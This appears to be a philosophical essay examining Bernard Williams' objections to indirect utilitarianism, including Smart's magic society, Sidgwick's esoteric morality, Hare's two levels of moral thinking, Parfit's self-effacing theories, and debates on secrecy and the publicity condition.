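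Williams concluded that people need a deep disposition to limit their responses, even when this may have very bad results in a particular case. He thought their responses should be firmly and reliably more limited than a utilitarian's, but he was not recommending pacifism, which sets one fixed limit whatever the threat. One reply is that there would be no such conflicts if everyone were a utilitarian, but Williams answered that the problem is how to deal with people who are not.

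A better reply is that the government can limit its own ability to strike first, by dismantling its first-strike missiles or requiring a parliamentary vote that takes three weeks. Its members could then remain utilitarians and still be safe neighbours. This works for some conflicts between states, but people in a family feud have no similar way to limit themselves, so for them Williams' conclusion looks right.

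### The magic society

Williams meant these to be utilitarian arguments, and a utilitarian can welcome them as such because they appeal to good and bad effects. He thought they showed that "utilitarianism's fate is to usher itself from the scene". If the best dispositions are not utilitarian, a utilitarian should still want people to have them. The utilitarian can still say that the world ought to contain whatever ways of thinking are best, but says it from an imaginary position outside the world. Williams thought this residual view was not worth calling utilitarianism.

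If some people still hold the view, we can ask who they are and how they treat everyone else. Smart unintentionally gave an example. He imagined a utilitarian speaking to people in a society governed by magical taboos. Keeping the taboos sometimes does harm, but it would be hard to persuade these people to become utilitarians, and if they lost their reverence for the taboos, they might fall into moral anarchy. Smart thought the utilitarian should therefore praise and blame people in ways that strengthen the taboos.

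He gave similar advice for other societies. When most people call someone wicked, they suggest something like a stain on his soul. A utilitarian does not believe in such a stain but may still find the word useful, just as a man about to be boiled by cannibals may find it useful to tell them that an eclipse shows the gods' displeasure.

Smart's utilitarians can influence the magic society without belonging to it. They reminded Williams of colonial administrators "running a system of indirect rule". Suppose such officials want to build a reservoir where a village buries its dead. The villagers say nobody may disturb their ancestors. The officials count this as 40 units of distress, but they know that saying so would enrage people. They pay the local oracle to announce that the ancestors have agreed to move, and the reservoir goes ahead, causing very little distress.

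Williams thought that any utilitarian government would have to manipulate a largely non-utilitarian public. If the public makes demands based on other values, the government must either ignore them and stay in power by other means, or manage the public as the officials manage the villagers. If the public makes no such demands, because people keep their other values for private life, the government has probably encouraged them to do so. He allowed that an unequal society can be decent while nobody in it realises that things could be different. But utilitarian rulers could not be so innocent, since they believe in changing people's attitudes by whatever methods work best.

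Smart's magic society is an extreme case. He thought that many people in an ordinary society could become utilitarians, and that utilitarians should sometimes try to improve traditional morality and sometimes support it. He also warned that it is always dangerous to influence people against their own convictions. But these are judgements about effects, and he had no other objection to the oracle.

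### Sidgwick and Government House

Henry Sidgwick, whom Smart followed on praise and blame, had already drawn the most uncomfortable conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes him as one of the most influential Victorian ethical philosophers. He published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and later held the Cambridge chair that Williams would also hold.

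Sidgwick thought that enlightened utilitarians might be able to live by refined rules with many exceptions, but that other people would probably do harm if they tried. He therefore thought it could be right to recommend privately what it would be wrong to advocate openly, or to do in secret what it would be wrong to do in public. He realised that most people would find this shocking, and thought it best that they should. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he concluded that the "doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric".

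In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. The name suits Sidgwick's career in some respects, because he served on Cambridge's Indian Civil Service Board and shared some of the racial and imperial attitudes of his time. But he was not cynical. In 1869 he gave up his college fellowship because he could no longer honestly subscribe to the articles of the Church of England. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later stopped openly attacking organised religion, apparently because he had decided that further attacks would not promote the general happiness.

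Sidgwick based his utilitarianism on a principle he considered self-evident, that one person's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being ought to aim at good in general. Williams replied that this is an ethical intuition, and that utilitarians need a second one, that nothing else matters at a basic level. Utilitarians may say that they accept fewer principles than their rivals, but Williams thought this was an advantage only if those principles were enough.

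Williams also had a deeper objection to the point of view itself. In *The point of view of the universe* (Williams, 2009), written in 1982, he argues that anyone who takes up Sidgwick's standpoint has to separate the theorist in himself from the dispositions that make him who he is. In 1985 he added that we have no reason to think we can understand those dispositions from no particular standpoint. A scientist may hope to describe the world in terms that don't depend on our place in it, but those are roughly the terms of physics, and nobody could work out how to live using only them.

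This last argument requires more impartiality of Sidgwick than his theory needs. Utilitarians need to be impartial between people, counting everyone equally, and they can do this in ordinary human terms. A judge can likewise be impartial between two neighbours while still thinking about fences, quarrels and sleepless nights. The objection about dissociation is much harder to answer, because a person who judges his own loyalties impartially may no longer be able to see them as he did before.

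### Archangels and proles

Hare's version of indirect utilitarianism does not need a ruling class. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles acquired in childhood. At the critical level, we examine a situation in as much detail as we like, without relying on moral intuitions. Hare thought that the logic of moral words then determines the answer. If I judge that someone ought to do something, I must accept the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, including those in which I am in someone else's position. I will therefore accept only the judgement that does best for everybody overall, which is what a direct utilitarian would recommend.

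Hare (1981) called his two model thinkers the archangel and the prole. The archangel knows everything relevant and has no human weaknesses, so he can rely on critical thinking alone. The prole cannot think critically at all and needs to get sound principles from someone else. Real people are partly like both. We need simple, general principles because no one could learn very complicated ones and no two situations are exactly alike. Without them, we would be like someone who gets into a car and has to work out from scratch how to use the steering wheel and the brake. The principles also guard us against bias in our own favour.

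Hare insisted that these principles are not rules of thumb. A navigator feels no guilt about departing from a rule of thumb, but a well-brought-up person feels guilty about telling even a justified lie. Hare imagined crossing back into West Berlin with a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, hidden in his luggage because the East German police would interrogate her about her father's escape. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies, and he feels guilty even though he is quite sure that he ought to lie. Hare thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

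This improves considerably on Smart, because Hare's traveller really does object to lying. It also gives Hare an answer to Sidgwick's division of society, since each of us can be both the theorist and the person who follows the rules. Williams thought Hare had only moved the division inside a single mind. The traveller is supposed to think critically in what the eighteenth-century moralist Joseph Butler called a "cool hour", and to believe the rest of the time that honesty matters in itself. But in the cool hour he regards his honesty as a device for producing good results. He has to forget this thought to stop it from weakening his honesty under pressure, and Williams compared such forgetting to the class barriers Sidgwick relied on.

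### Holding both levels

Some people seem to think at both levels without having to forget either. A doctor may know that she must keep patients' secrets because patients would not otherwise talk freely, and still feel that gossiping about a patient would betray him. Knowing the rule's purpose does not weaken this feeling, and probably strengthens it. Most people could think about promises and queues in the same way, and for rules of this sort Hare is right that a person can be wholehearted at one level and critical at the other.

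Friendship is more difficult. Suppose that Nell, whose friend Tom stole from the sports club, concludes on reflection that loyalty is a useful habit. She can accept this and still care about Tom, just as a mother can accept that evolution explains her love for her baby. But evolution only explains the mother's love, and she doesn't have to use that explanation to decide what to do. Nell is supposed to use Hare's critical level to justify her loyalty and to decide when it should give way. If her final reason for being loyal is that loyal people produce more well-being, then Tom himself is no longer her final reason, even if she usually thinks only of him.

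Hare could reply that Nell has to think critically at some point, because her intuitions about justice and loyalty conflict and she would be arguing in a circle if she used her intuitions to decide which to trust. Williams did not accept that critical thinking is the only alternative to arguing in a circle. He borrowed Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing their ship at sea, who can replace any plank while standing on others but cannot take the whole ship apart at once. Nell can similarly question her loyalty in light of her sense of fairness, and later question her sense of fairness in light of something else, without ever having to set aside all her moral convictions at once.

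A person can therefore combine the two levels for much of morality, where everybody can see the purpose of the rules. This is much harder with the commitments that Williams discussed under the name of integrity. George could hardly take his opposition to chemical weapons as seriously as he does while regarding it as a useful reaction that his parents gave him. Hare might answer that this is worth accepting because it gives us a way to correct our upbringing. Many people brought up with cruel prejudices have felt as sure of them as George does of his conviction. But that is a reason to examine our convictions, which the sailors can also do.

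### A theory that it would be better not to believe

Derek Parfit did not think that utilitarians need to find room for their theory in everyday thinking. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he assumes for the sake of argument that the outcome would be worse if we were all "pure do-gooders", people who always try to make things go as well as possible. Such people would seldom act on the strong desires that bring most of our happiness. If this is true, consequentialists ought to try not to become pure do-gooders. Parfit denied that this makes their theory fail in its own terms, because they would be following the theory when they tried.

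Parfit's example is Clare, who gives her child some benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. Like Juan when he pays for the extra trip, she does what she believes is wrong, but she acts out of a love that it would be wrong for her to get rid of. Parfit calls this "blameless wrongdoing".

Some philosophers would say that if Clare ought to have this disposition, she cannot be acting wrongly when she acts on it. Parfit answers with a story in which a blackmailer threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. Parfit ought to agree, although he knows that the blackmailer will later use the film to make him help with minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. Most people would accept that he ought to make himself vulnerable to blackmail, and that it will still be wrong of him to help with the crimes.

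The same distinction applies to the two governments. Suppose the utilitarian one has rightly become unable to strike first, and its neighbour is about to attack anyway. If it holds back, 400 more people will die than if it strikes. Parfit could say that the government acts wrongly by holding back but is not to blame. Williams' argument may therefore show that people should be disposed against pre-emptive strikes, but it does not show that every such strike is wrong.

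Parfit also considers whether it might be better if nobody believed consequentialism. A theory is self-effacing if, supposing it is true, we ought to make ourselves believe a different one. We might need hypnosis to do this, and we would have to hide the process from future historians. Parfit doubts that things would come to this, but he does not think that being self-effacing would prove the theory false. The effects of believing something are separate from whether it is true. For example, a sugar pill may help only the patients who wrongly believe that it contains a drug.

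This fully answers anyone who infers that utilitarianism is false from the harm that believing it would do. Williams was more careful, and left open whether his argument showed "that utilitarianism is unacceptable, or merely that no one ought to accept it". How much these conclusions differ depends on what morality is. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, a moral theory can be true even if believing it does harm, like the fact about the pill. But Smart offered utilitarianism only as an attitude for benevolent people to adopt. If they ought not to adopt it, he cannot reply that it is true anyway. So Sidgwick can use Parfit's answer, but Smart cannot, or not easily.

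### In defence of secrecy

Few consequentialists have been willing to defend Sidgwick on secrecy, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer do so directly in their 2010 paper *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to advocate in public.

It is hard to see how a consequentialist could deny that some acts are right only if they stay secret. Suppose that a tax inspector cancels a fine that a widow cannot pay, and nobody else notices. She gains 10 units of utility. If the newspapers reported it, thousands of people would stop paying their fines, and the loss would be 1,000 units, so the inspector does good only as long as nobody knows. *Publicity in morality*, a reply to De Lazari-Radek and Singer, explains that such conclusions follow from judging every act by its consequences, because recommending and blaming are acts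 too. It may even be right to do something that it would be wrong to recommend in private.

Critics of utilitarianism also accept much secrecy. The police may ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, and they have good reason not to announce the margin they allow. A mother may let one child stay up late and hope the others are asleep. So keeping an exception quiet does not in itself show contempt for other people.

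Secrecy about moral standards is more troubling. Suppose Singer believes that people with comfortable incomes ought to give away half of what they earn, and he is speaking to 1,000 people who earn £40,000 each. If he asks for half, ten of them agree and give £200,000 in total. If he asks for 5 per cent, 200 agree and give £400,000. He does more good by asking for less than he thinks they owe. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan accuses Singer of a deception of roughly this kind. But a campaigner who asks for 5 per cent deceives people only if he tells them that they have no duty to give more.

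Climate change raises a similar question. If one person's holiday flight makes no difference to the harm that climate change does, a direct utilitarian seems to have no objection to the flight. Yet telling everyone so could do a great deal of harm. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, consider whether Sidgwick's idea could help consequentialists with this problem.

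De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not want to revive Government House utilitarianism. According to *Publicity in morality*, they accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to support openness in ethics and to avoid secrecy in most circumstances. Hare's remarks about bias give them another reason. If people easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie is for the best, so will officials who lie to the public, and nobody outside the office will be able to correct them. A utilitarian who takes this seriously should hardly ever trust himself, or anyone else, to belong to Sidgwick's enlightened few.

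### Truth and legitimacy

Many philosophers think a moral theory is acceptable only if people could openly teach and follow it. They call this the publicity condition. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) distinguishes three versions and argues that even the most plausible one begs the question and is unreasonably demanding.

As a condition on moral truth, it does seem to beg the question against utilitarians. We could defend it by saying that morality is essentially a code that people share and use to justify themselves to each other. If so, it makes no sense to speak of a moral truth that most people should not know. But utilitarians think an act is right because of its effect on people's well-being, and they have no reason to accept a definition of morality that excludes their view from the start.

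The condition is much more plausible when it applies to governments. The villagers whose burial ground is now under water have a complaint against the officials even if the reservoir was for the best. Nobody told them the real reason for the decision, so they could not argue with it. People can accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair chance to contest it, and the officials used the oracle to deny them that chance. A utilitarian may reply that legitimacy matters only because governments do more good when people trust them, but on that view the officials could keep paying the oracle as long as he kept the secret.

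Williams treated openness mainly as a political ideal, which he associated with Rawls and the hopes of the Enlightenment. He described it as the hope that a society's ethical institutions should not depend on its members misunderstanding them. He did not think people must be able to state everything they live by. He wrote that it is "merely decent" to hope that a personal relationship does not rest on deceit, but idiotic to think that anyone could make its basis completely explicit.

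The "Government House" label is thus a strong objection to utilitarians who govern in secret but a weak objection to the claim that utilitarianism is true. Sidgwick and Parfit can keep that claim, but they give up part of the theory's appeal. Many people hoped it would provide a common currency for settling public disputes by open calculation. If most people should not think in that currency, an official cannot use it to settle an argument with them about a reservoir or a motorway.
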